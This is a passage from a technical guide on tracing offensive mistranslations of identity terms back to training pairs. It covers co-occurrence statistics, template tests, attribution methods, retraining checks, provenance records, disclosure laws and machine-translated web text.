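When the slur is rare with both sets of terms, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is roughly $\sqrt{1/30+1/5}\approx0.48$. This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 24 to 158. The range is wide because there are only five slurs among the controls, but even its lower end points to a fault specific to the group. If 300 of the 5,000 control pairs had contained the slur, the ratio would have been about 1, and the auditor would look for spam instead. (With no slurs at all among the controls, the formula breaks down, but Fisher's exact test still works.)

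Good controls name a different group but otherwise resemble the identity term. They should be about as common, come from the same websites and appear in the same kinds of sentence. For "Muslims", the set might include "Christians", "Buddhists" and "teachers". Using only other minorities would be risky, since the same hostile site may contain insults against several of them, and a control with the same fault makes the identity term's pairings look normal. Complaints about the identity group should be compared with complaints about the control groups, because a slur that appears only in hostile sentences may be lost in an average over all sentences.

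The comparison can still mislead when groups appear in different kinds of news. Even if every translation is perfect, "terrorist" will appear more often opposite the name of a people at war than opposite "teachers". This is another reason to count the word only when nothing in the input corresponds to it.

### Duplicates, quotations and double meanings

All these tests treat each pair as independent evidence, but mined pairs often come from copied or lightly edited pages. Suppose 38 of the 40 pairs with the slur are versions of one sentence. Keeping one version leaves three pairs with both words, and $G^2$ falls from 221 to about 3, which would not be significant even in a single test. Exact deduplication misses near-copies, so the auditor has to group them or count each website only once.

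The deduplicated count shows whether many writers use the slur independently, while the raw count better reflects what the model will learn. If the raw count is much larger, deleting one site or one repeated sentence may solve the problem.

News about abuse causes false alarms. An English report might say that a man shouted "a racist insult" at a Black woman, while the translation prints the insult itself. The slur then appears alongside the identity term, but an aligner should link the slur to "insult". Censored words also cause false alarms. If the input spells the slur with asterisks and step 1 fails to restore it, a faithful translation will look like added toxicity.

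A word with two meanings can hide a real fault. For example, converting text to lowercase makes "Polish" identical to "polish". Suppose 500 pairs in a corpus concern Polish people and 40 of them have a slur in the output, while another 9,500 pairs concern shoe polish. Counting them together lowers the conditional probability of a slur given the word from 8% to 0.4%. Keeping the original capitals would help, except at the start of a sentence. An ambiguous word in the output, such as an insult that is also an animal name, causes false alarms instead, which readers can usually spot by looking at a few examples.

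### Tools for searching large corpora

A simple program can count the word pairings in one pass through the corpus. Search tools are useful beforehand for checking a suspicion and afterward for finding the sentences behind a result.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools for studying large text collections such as C4, OSCAR and The Pile. The tools search with Elasticsearch, which keeps an *inverted index*, a list, for each word, of the documents that contain it. Elasticsearch can count the documents with a given word and answer queries that combine words with "and", "or" and "not". The same software could search a parallel corpus, though these collections are not parallel, if the auditor stored each pair as a document with separate fields for input and output. A query could then find pairs with the identity term in the input, the slur in the output and no slur in the input.

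Other tools, of which infini-gram is the best known, use a *suffix array*, a sorted list of every position in the text, to find any exact phrase quickly. They work very well for checking how often a phrase occurs or whether a sentence recurs on many pages. They are less suited to the main task, where the two words can appear anywhere on opposite sides of a training pair.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends the suffix array to find phrases with similar meanings, including those with an added or missing word. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these "soft" searches took less than 0.3 seconds, and exact searches were about 33 times faster than with infini-gram. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes. Soft search could find misspellings and variants of a slur that the lists lack. But it measures similarity by the contexts in which words usually appear, so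 a search for a slur may also return the neutral name for the group, and a person still has to sort the results.

These tools may be most useful for faults that did not start in the pairs. Instagram's "terrorist" error may be one of these. An auditor with access to the model's other training text could count how often "Palestinian" appears near "terrorist" and compare that with the counts for other nationalities.

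## Testing the trained model and tracing its errors to pairs

A corpus search shows what a model could have learned, but the auditor has to translate sentences with the model to find out what it did learn. In a *template test*, the auditor fills the gap in a fixed sentence, such as "I am a ___ parent", with one identity term after another. Because the inputs are harmless, an offensive word in a translation is an error. Only the term changes, so comparing the translations shows which groups the error affects.

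### What 472,991 template sentences found

HolisticBias combines nearly 600 descriptors with nouns like "parent" or "kid" and with templates that range from neutral questions to "I hate ...". This produces 472,991 English sentences, about 780 for the average descriptor. Costa-jussà and colleagues translated all of them into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter model from *No Language Left Behind*, then checked the nearly 78 million translations against that project's word lists. None of the English originals had matched the lists, so each match in a translation was either added toxicity or a false alarm.

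The share of flagged translations ranged from 0% to 5% by language and averaged 0.36%. The team had excluded languages above 5% because it judged their word lists faulty, so the upper limit is partly artificial. All but 13 languages were below 1%, while Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin were above 2%. A language's rate had almost no correlation with its chrF score (−0.06), so a good quality score doesn't indicate a low rate of flagged translations.

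| Category of descriptor | Translations flagged |
|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 3.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 1.5% |
| Gender and sex | 0.7% |
| Ability | 0.4% |

Sexual orientation had the highest rate of any real identity category, and "queer", "gay" and "lesbian" were among the worst terms. But nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle" did even worse. Some of these words have slang meanings, and "doff" resembles a South African slang word for "stupid". The result also suggests, however, that a model may produce an insult just because it does not know a word. An auditor should therefore test equally rare harmless words before concluding that the data contains a slur for a small group.

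The offensive word aligned with the descriptor in 75.6% of the flagged sentences, with another word of the template in 17.4%, and with the noun in 7.0%. We would expect this if the model had mostly learned bad translations of the identity terms themselves. In Yoruba and Luo, however, most of the offensive words aligned with the template, almost always with "worst" in "I think ... are the worst". An auditor of those languages should search the corpus for bad translations of "worst", because the error may have nothing to do with the identity term.

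### Why ordinary test sentences miss the fault

Native speakers checked the hits in seven languages and confirmed 13,375 offensive translations from HolisticBias but only five from FLORES-200, four in Kinyarwanda and one in Chinese.

Most of this gap arises because the FLORES-200 test set has only about 1,000 sentences. At the HolisticBias rates, that many sentences would have produced about 29 confirmed cases across these languages, so the template sentences were roughly six times as likely to trigger the fault. The difference is clearest for Basque, where about ten cases were expected and none were found. A developer who tested only on FLORES-200 would have missed the problem in Basque, even though the model produced 4,757 confirmed offensive translations into that language on HolisticBias.

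Testing a few sentences per term is not enough either. "Queer" was translated as an offensive word in 374 sentences in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. If "queer" occurs in about 780 sentences, like the average descriptor, the Catalan error rate is 3%. An auditor who checked ten random sentences would then miss the error nearly three times in four, and would need to check about 96 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

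Templates expressing love or hate for a group produced offensive translations much more often than other templates did. HolisticBias imitates conversation between two people, and Costa-jussà and colleagues point out that it can't measure how biographies are translated, which is where Instagram's "terrorist" appeared. An auditor should therefore add templates that resemble the text users will translate, as well as complaints like those that triggered WeChat's slur. Suspicious pairs from the corpus search are also a good source of test sentences, provided the auditor changes them enough to test more than memorisation.

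Testing translation *from* other languages requires templates in those languages. For *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), Tan, Hansanti and colleagues had linguists translate the patterns and descriptors separately, in every form the grammar requires, such as the four forms of "deaf" in Spanish. Software then combined the parts into about six million sentences in eight languages. These sentences triggered added toxicity in up to 2.3% of translations. *MT-LENS* (2024), a testing toolkit, automates the original English test. It removes any input that a classifier labels toxic, then runs three detectors on the translations and scores the flagged ones with a quality-estimation model.

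#### Translation by large language models

*Omnilingual MT*, the newest broad comparison, used OmniTOX to test two conventional translation models and two language models in 207 languages. The table gives the share of translations flagged for added toxicity.

| System | Type | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 3B | Translation model | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | Translation model | 0.69% | 0.04% |
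| OMT-LLaMA | Language model | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Language model | 0.25% | 0.06% |

The paper concludes that none of the four adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. The language models look slightly better when translating into English, but there is almost no difference when translating from it. The larger problem is that the test sentences were harmless, professionally written text, which the paper acknowledges may, like FLORES, fail to trigger added toxicity. It suggests trying more suitable data, such as Tan and colleagues' set. Until somebody tests current language models on such data, these rates are weak evidence that the models have no slur stored for a particular group.

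### Mistranslation or hallucination

Once a template has produced an offensive word, it helps to know whether the model was translating something in the input. A method called ALTI+ estimates this for models that have a separate encoder and decoder. When such a model writes a word, it draws on both the input sentence and the words it has already written. ALTI+ measures how much each of these contributes at every layer of the network, then combines the layers. If $r_{t,s}$ is the contribution of input word $s$ to output word $t$, the *source contribution* is

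$$c_t=\sum_s r_{t,s}$$

The rest comes from the model's own earlier output, so a low source contribution suggests a hallucination.

Costa-jussà and colleagues give an example of each type of error. In its French translation of "I love being chubby", the model followed an adjective meaning "fat" with a word for a female cat that is also a vulgar term for the vulva. The second word matches nothing in the English, and the model relied mostly on its own output to produce it. In "Hi! I'm a gangly child", the model translated "gangly" with a Catalan insult similar to "bastard". The source sentence contributed more here, though still less than it does to a correct translation, which suggests that the model had learned a wrong meaning for "gangly".

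After a mistranslation, the auditor should look for pairs with the term in the input and the insult in the output. After a hallucination, it makes more sense to look for all outputs that contain the insult, whatever their input. Hallucinations can come from bad pairs too. In experiments by Raunak and colleagues, a model whose training data paired one output with 1,000 different inputs sometimes produced that output for an unrelated sentence.

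ALTI+ is much less useful for deciding whether a particular word is an error. Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a source contribution below 40% as a likely sign of hallucination. They chose that threshold because toxicity was especially high below it. Among words aligned with descriptors, only 45.6% of the toxic ones were above the threshold, which suggests that many were mistranslations. But only 54.8% of the harmless words were above it, so the rule would treat almost half of ordinary translations as likely hallucinations. About 0.30% of all translations had a toxic word aligned with the descriptor, compared with about 0.36% of those below the threshold.

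#### Stable and unstable translations

The team also measured whether the translation of a descriptor stayed the same when the noun changed. For each descriptor and template, they collected the aligned words across 30 nouns and calculated the *Gini impurity*,

$$G=1-\sum_w p_w^2$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the 30 translations that use the word $w$. If all 30 use the same word, $G=0$. If they use two words equally often, $G=0.5$, and if they use 30 different words, $G\approx0.97$.

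A rule that selects translations with a source contribution below 40% and a $G$ above 0.9 flagged 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. Toxicity in the flagged group was 0.60%, twice the overall rate, but that is still only about six toxic translations per 1,000 flagged, and the rule misses more than three quarters of all toxic translations. The team offers it as a partial explanation of toxicity, not as a detector.

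The rule can also miss the harmful correspondences that a model has learned most thoroughly. A $G$ above 0.9 requires at least eleven different translations of the same descriptor, but a model that has learned such a correspondence thoroughly will use the same slur for all 30 nouns and score 0. The auditor should therefore count how often each offensive word recurs. One insult in 30 translations may be an accident, but the same slur in 25 of them almost certainly reflects something the model has learned.

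### Following an error back to the data

The easiest way to find the source of a slur is to search the corpus for the slur together with the identity term. Tools that match only the output are less suitable. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo, an open language model, for passages that appear word for word in its answers. This takes 4.5 seconds per answer on average, without graphics processors. But the tool keeps only about one match for every 20 tokens of output, favouring long and unusual passages, so for a short translation it may show only one passage, which may not contain the slur.

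Small changes in wording can also keep OLMoTrace from finding the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found that it scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating matches as causes of the output.

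Word searches also fail when the pairs that caused an error share no words with it. *Training-data attribution* tries to find such pairs using the model itself. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the underlying question is how a prediction would change if a training example were altered or missing. Retraining the model once for every example would answer this, but it usually requires too much computation.

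*Influence functions* estimate the answer from gradients. The gradient of a pair describes how the misfit $L$ on that pair changes as the model's adjustable numbers change. If a training pair $z$ and an offensive translation $z'$ have similar gradients, training on $z$ also makes $z'$ more probable. The estimate is

$$I(z,z')\approx\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for how the model's parameters interact. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it in full for a large model. EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer, TRAK compresses the gradients, and TracIn omits $H$ and averages over several training checkpoints.

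#### A test with planted mistranslations

*Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (Lam, Hasler and Hieber, 2022) tested TracIn on almost exactly this problem. The researchers planted four consistent errors in German–English training data, such as "Italy" as the translation of *Deutschland*, and trained a translation system on the data. They took wrong translations from the system and ranked subsets of the training pairs by their influence on those translations. Roughly a quarter of the pairs in these subsets contained a planted error.

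When Lam and colleagues ranked pairs using the gradient of the whole network, only 50% of the top 1% contained the planted error. The gradient of a sentence reflects all its words, most of which have nothing to do with the mistake. They therefore subtracted the gradient of the same translation with the error corrected, which raised that share to 99%. An auditor can easily do the same for a slur, using the neutral word as the correction.

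The method also found pairs that a word list could not have found. The team added 176,004 of Khayrallah and Koehn's untranslated pairs and probed the system with sentences it had wrongly copied. Planted copies made up 99% of the top-ranked 10%, even though their wording differed. The uncorrected gradient worked best here, so the auditor has to adapt the method to the type of error.

It was still hard to decide where to cut off the list of suspected pairs. The influence scores dropped sharply within the first 50 pairs and then levelled off, although each error had between 925 and 7,417 planted pairs. Cutting the list at the largest gap between scores would have removed fewer than five pairs on average. Lam and colleagues did not retrain the system without the suspected pairs, so their results show how well the method finds planted pairs, but not whether removing the suspects would have fixed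 the system.

#### Reliability in 2025 and 2026

Harmful correspondences are defined by repetition, which is a serious problem for these methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a four-billion-parameter language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. BM25, a standard word-search formula, did well throughout, though the invented facts contained distinctive words that made the right documents easy to find.

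Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how these methods score a document. Most of them average over all its words, although only a few contain the evidence. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a word. If the model has learned to predict a slur with 99% probability, this factor cuts the slur's contribution to a hundredth, and the training pair it came from can look unimportant.

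Removing this factor and scoring only the most influential words raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Changing the loss function also helped on an existing set of real facts, where the team deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. The resulting drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These tests used single-token answers, so they don't show how well the changes work for whole translations.

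Another weakness is that harmless examples can look like harmful ones. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and had each method rank the full set. It then repeated the test after adding examples of hostile prompts with safe answers. The scores below are the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The attribution methods used a model with about one billion parameters.

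| Method | Type | Without similar safe examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Attribution | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS | Attribution | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gradient similarity | Attribution | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard | Classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A corpus also contains pairs that only resemble the harmful ones, such as harmless sentences about the same group and faithful translations of insults. Influence scores may rank these alongside the harmful pairs, so native speakers still need to read the flagged pairs before anyone deletes them.

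Attribution also takes a lot of computation. In a separate test that used attribution to select training data, Jiao and colleagues estimated that gradient similarity required 11 times as much computation as random selection. They could not run EK-FAC on their eight-billion-parameter model. The main experiments by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 GPU hours, although they covered many methods and datasets. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a newer software library, handles models of up to seven billion parameters. In its tests, using more of each gradient brought the estimates closer to the results of real retraining but took longer.

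For most slurs, it therefore seems best to start with the word search and use attribution only if the search finds too few pairs to explain the fault.

### Retraining to establish the cause

Finding 40 pairs with the slur does not prove that the model learned it from them, because the model could have learned it from ordinary text in one language or from pairs that the search missed. Influence scores do not prove it either, because they only estimate what retraining would show. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining without the suspect data "the ground-truth definition of influence".

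The auditor should remove the suspect pairs as a group. In the earlier 50-pair example, deleting one of the 15 slur pairs lowers the slur's share from 30% to 29%, and the slur is still the most likely output. Testing the pairs one at a time would make each of them look harmless, even though together they cause the whole fault.

Removing pairs also leaves fewer examples of the term, which can change its translation for other reasons. A fair test therefore needs a control that loses the same number of pairs at random. For the 50-pair example, a perfectly fitted model would give these results:

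| Training data | Slur | Translation A |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 pairs | 30% | 24% |
| 15 pairs removed at random | 30% on average | 24% on average |
| The 15 slur pairs removed | 0% | 34% |
| The slur replaced with translation A | 0% | 54% |

Correcting the pairs works better here than deleting them because it keeps all the examples of a rare term, but a native speaker has to choose the replacement and fix any grammar that depends on it.

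Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so the auditor should train each version several times, as Yu and colleagues did with eight runs per condition. Every model should be tested on templates that were not used to find the suspects. The auditor should record the slur's probability as well as the top translation, because a slur can remain likely even when it is no longer the top translation.

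If the slur disappears from the model's output only when the suspect pairs are removed or corrected, those pairs caused it in that training setup. If the slur still appears, it also has another source, and the auditor should check pairs with misspelled or inflected forms of the slur and any single-language text the model was trained on.

This is practical for a translation model covering two languages. Lam and colleagues trained theirs in six hours on one cloud machine. When Costa-jussà and colleagues retrained models to test toxicity filters, they limited each run to 12 hours on eight graphics processors. At that limit, training all four versions in the table three times would take about 1,150 processor-hours.

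Almost no one can retrain a large language model from scratch over one slur. If the suspect pairs were used only in fine-tuning, the auditor can repeat just that stage. Jiao and colleagues did this on a small scale, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic, and the retrained model behaved more safely. Otherwise, the auditor can train a smaller model on the same pairs, though it may not learn the same mistakes as the large one.

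The *tail-patch* test, which requires less compute, trains the finished model a little further on the suspected pairs and measures how much more probable the bad output becomes. An increase shows that the model can learn the slur from these pairs, but not that it did, since a model that had learned the slur from other data might respond in the same way.

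## Recording where each pair came from

Deleting the pairs behind a slur fixes one version of a dataset, but the next crawl may bring them back unless the auditor knows how they got in. To find out, the auditor needs each pair's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what each processing step did to it. Developers should save this record while they build the dataset, because much of it is hard or impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

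### What to record for each pair

| Field | What it helps an auditor work out |
|---|---|
| Web address of each side | Whether bad pairs share a website, and whether both sentences came from the same one |
| Crawl date or snapshot | Where to find the archived page, and the latest date at which somebody could have written the text |
| Encoder, mining method and score | Whether a loose threshold let the pair in |
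| Language and script of each side, with the classifier's confidence | Whether the fault began with a wrong language label |
| Every filter the pair passed, with version and score | Which filter missed the fault, and whether a stricter threshold would have caught it |
| Number of copies and their addresses | Whether the pair is an isolated mistake or spam |
| Licence, and where the publisher states it | Whether the auditor may publish examples or a corrected version |
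| For generated text: model version, full prompt, sampling settings, date and source of the input | Whether one model or one prompt produced all the errors |

Most of these values exist at some point in the pipeline, so the developer mainly has to save them. At 500 bytes per pair, the records for 100 million pairs would take up about 50 gigabytes, which costs little to store.

Recording a filter's score is much more useful than recording only that the pair passed. If most of the bad pairs scored just above the threshold, raising it slightly may remove them, but no threshold will separate them from good translations if both scored equally well. For generated pairs, it is also important to record which model produced them, because reading the text may not reveal what that model passed on. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher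 Traits More Recoverable* that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it.

### How a web address can solve a case

In the invented corpus described earlier, 12,500 inputs contain an identity term, and 1,000 of their outputs contain a slur. The auditor groups these pairs by the website each output sentence came from.

| Website of the output | Pairs with the term | Pairs with the slur | Share |
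|---|---|---|---|
| One spam site | 960 | 940 | 98% |
| All other sites | 11,540 | 60 | 0.5% |

Removing the spam site lowers the rate from 8% to 0.5%. Without the addresses, the auditor would have to search for the slur and might also delete faithful translations of offensive sentences. The site's other pairs are probably also worthless, including any with slurs that nobody has listed, and the auditor can check this by reading a few dozen of them.

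The developer can tell how the fault arose from the web addresses of the inputs. If the 940 inputs come from hundreds of unrelated sites, the mining software matched them with the spam by mistake, and the developer should check the encoder and the threshold. If they come from the spam site's own English pages, the site published the bad translations itself, and a better encoder would still match them. The developer should read the remaining 60 pairs separately, because they may have a different cause.

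Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, used addresses in much the same way to audit the Yiddish part of mC4, a large multilingual web corpus. They looked for pages that had the code for Yiddish in their addresses and seemed to be one of many automatic translations of the same site. They also ran a second language classifier and checked hundreds of websites and sampled pages by hand. Of about 144,000 pages, at least 29.8% were machine-translated, 21.9% were in Hebrew, and only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. mC4 contains single-language text, but the same check works on either side of a translation pair.

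### Records that describe whole datasets

Most published records describe whole datasets rather than individual pairs. The largest audit of these records is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which legal and machine-learning experts traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections used to fine-tune language models. They compared the licences shown on three websites with what they found in the original papers and repositories.

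| Website | No licence given | Licence too permissive | Restricted datasets shown as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

After the audit, only 31% of the datasets still had no known licence, so in most cases the information existed but the websites had not carried it over.

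The "too permissive" column needs some care, because it includes datasets for which the website gave no licence at all while the real one restricted use. The last column, calculated from the same data, counts only restricted datasets that a website presented as free for commercial use. By that measure Hugging Face was wrong about 28% of them and Papers with Code about 2%. (These figures depend on treating OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which Mahari and colleagues acknowledge is disputed.)

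Licences matter less to this kind of audit than web addresses do, but they are a good test of record-keeping in general. A licence is a short label with legal consequences, so if the websites lose it, they are unlikely to preserve mining scores.

The Initiative's tools record each dataset's name, creators, licences, languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format, publication date and original text sources. These details can narrow a search. For instance, 2.5% of the datasets draw on OpenSubtitles, one of the collections in which *No Language Left Behind* found more one-sided toxicity than in mined data. But the tools have no fields for an individual pair's address, score or filters. One collection, xP3x, contains 886 million examples in 467 datasets, an average of about 1.9 million each. An auditor could use the records to find the right dataset but would still have to search it for the spam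 site.

Datasheets have the same limitation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed them, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet contains answers to more than fifty questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, how they processed it and who maintains it (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). It is a good place to explain decisions that affect every pair, such as the mining threshold or the choice of languages. Mahari and colleagues point out that people have to read datasheets one by one, which is impractical for a model trained on hundreds of datasets. Their *data provenance cards* hold similar information in a form that software can search and combine.

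OPUS, a widely used public library of parallel corpora, also describes its holdings mainly by corpus, listing the release, languages and size of each. Its simplest download format is two text files, in which each line of one translates the same line of the other. These files contain no addresses. Some corpora come with extra files of identifiers or scores, which are matched to the sentences line by line, so a user who filters or shuffles the sentences without doing the same to the extra files can no longer match them.

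### What disclosure laws reveal

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

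*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five of the required summaries by 12 January 2026. By August there were 39, with about 20 still missing, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The lab mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them, and most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

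Even a perfect summary would not reveal a harmful correspondence, for several reasons:

- *Websites.* Companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of text (smaller companies list fewer). The list does not cover public datasets that somebody else compiled, which include most mined corpora.
- *Public datasets.* A company has to name only those that exceed 3% of its public data of the same type. If it trains on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 30 billion. A corpus of 100 million pairs with 50 tokens each has only 5 billion, so the company can describe it in general terms.
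- *Amounts.* The template offers three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
- *Generated data.* The company names the models that produced the data if they are on the market, but need not give prompts or settings.

A list of sources cannot show which sentences the mining software matched, so it cannot reveal a harmful pair made from two harmless pages. The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets, and the summaries mainly serve copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data. For an outside auditor, they are mainly useful for identifying public corpora and teacher models to examine.

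California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar limits. It requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including how the developer cleaned the data and whether any of it is synthetic. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures vague and argues that even a fuller list of contents would not explain why a developer included them. The AI company xAI is challenging the law. A court heard its appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

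### Machine-translated web pages

A web address shows where a sentence appeared, but not whether a person or a program translated it. If 40 sites use the same translation plug-in and each contains a slur it produced, counting each website once, as in the corpus search, gives 40 pieces of evidence when there is only one. Removing one of those sites will not help much, because the others use the same plug-in.

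The best-known attempt to measure this is *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024). They reasoned that text available in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated, since adding a language by machine costs almost nothing compared with human translation. They grouped CCMatrix pairs that shared a sentence, so if "hello" was paired with "hola" and also with "olá", all three went into the same group. They processed the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest and removed near-copies, which left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

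To check their reasoning, they scored a million pairs in each of eight translation directions with a quality-estimation model.

| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Quality fell as the number of languages rose, in almost every step and every direction. Groups of three or more languages accounted for 57.1% of the sentences. This figure covers only sentences for which the mining software had found a translation, which were 9.4% of the English sentences in the crawl and 17.5% of the French ones. It also includes human translations into several languages, so it does not measure the share of the web that is machine-translated. The problem is worse for smaller languages. The average group size was 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data, against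 4.0 for the ten with the most.

The evidence is indirect, because nobody labelled the sentences as human or machine translations. But the ParaCrawl team told Thompson and colleagues that, in smaller languages that popular translation systems cover, simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins discard most of the pairs ParaCrawl collects. This supports Thompson and colleagues' conclusion.

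Mining also seems to favour machine translations. Measured with LASER, human translations from English into German had an average cosine similarity of 86.7% with the original, compared with 89.5% for machine translations of the same text. For English into Japanese, the gap was 3.9 points. A high mining score is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the translation.

These results explain how a model's old errors can end up in a later model's training data. Suppose a translator renders a neutral term as a slur, and website owners publish its output. The company later fixes the translator, but the pages stay online. A crawler collects them, the encoder matches them with their originals, and the next model learns the slur even though the translator no longer produces it. Many machine-translated pages come from systems much worse than today's, because free machine translation has been online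 since 1997. No study has yet traced a particular slur through this whole process, but each step is common.

#### Later measurements and detectors

CCMatrix uses crawls from 2017 to 2020, and there is no equally broad measurement of newer ones. Apart from the Yiddish audit, the later evidence is patchy. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), an automatic classifier labelled 3.3% of English documents as machine-translated. We would expect this figure to be low, since most machine-translated text is translated from English into other languages. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) notes that some smaller Wikipedia editions also contain machine-translated text, which native speakers may not understand.

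Detecting machine translation from the text alone is still unreliable. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether three large language models from 2025 could tell human from machine translations in four languages without seeing the original. The models flagged between 14% and 60% of the machine translations. Some results were worse than guessing. For example, on English conversational sentences, GPT-5 flagged 20% of the human translations but only 14% of the machine ones. The best result was for Spanish legislation, where Claude Opus 4 flagged 60% of the machine translations and 12% of the human ones. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt did not reliably help, and made the results for Spanish much worse.

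Smaller classifiers trained for the task did well on the kind of text and translation systems they were trained on, but missed many more machine translations when either changed. Detection generally improved with longer passages, up to 300 tokens. A developer should therefore run a detector on whole pages, before splitting them into sentences for mining, and save the score with each pair. Good translations were the hardest to detect, and a translation with a single slur may be excellent otherwise. It makes sense to combine the detector with plug-in markers in the page's code and the number of languages in which the sentence appears.

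Developers need not delete all machine-translated text. Idahl and colleagues cite studies on Basque and Indian languages in which models trained on such text could compete with models trained on native text in standard tests. Their own corpus is openly machine-translated, so anyone who finds a repeated error in it knows to check the machine translation. Unlabelled translations are the danger, because they can be mistaken for the independent work of many people.

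### How records get lost

Provenance is easiest to lose when merging corpora. For example, a developer who joins ten corpora into one file and keeps only the columns they all share is left with two columns of sentences and no record of which corpus each pair came from.

Deduplication hides how many websites a bad pair came from. Suppose the same pair appears on 400 websites. The software keeps one copy with one address, so the pair looks like an isolated mistake. If the auditor then blocks that website, the next build will keep a copy from one of the other 399. The auditor has to block the pair itself, or have the developer save every address before removing the copies.

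Datasets lose information each time somebody repackages them. Mahari and colleagues observe that original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging, and their volunteers had to scan about 500 papers to recover them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit, looked at datasets that came with both a full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder, and found that only 27.59% of the models trained on them kept the notice. Of the applications built on properly documented models, 5.75% kept the model's notice. Often there is no record to follow. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a figure of only 7.1% for the share of Hugging Face models that declare their training data in their metadata.

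The best protection is to give every pair a permanent identifier and keep its history in a separate table that each step adds to and never overwrites. A step that changes the text should create a new identifier and record the old one, and a step that merges copies should keep all their identifiers. Later users can then delete their own copy of the table to save space without destroying it for everyone else.

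If the records are gone, the auditor can search for the exact sentences on the web or in archived crawls, using the text-search tools described earlier. This works best for long, distinctive sentences. The search may find several pages with the same text, and it cannot show which one the developer used or what score the pair received.

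## Filters for misaligned and badly translated pairs

Developers rarely train on a mined corpus without first running it through a series of filters. These range from fast rules that can process billions of pairs to large models that score each translation. The filters remove a lot of bad data, but they aren't designed to find slurs, and they can strengthen a harmful correspondence by removing the other errors around it.

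An example can show how each filter would treat a slur. The input is "Our new neighbours are Muslims and have two children", and its translation is fluent and accurate except that it uses a slur for Muslims.

### Deduplication, length and ratio rules

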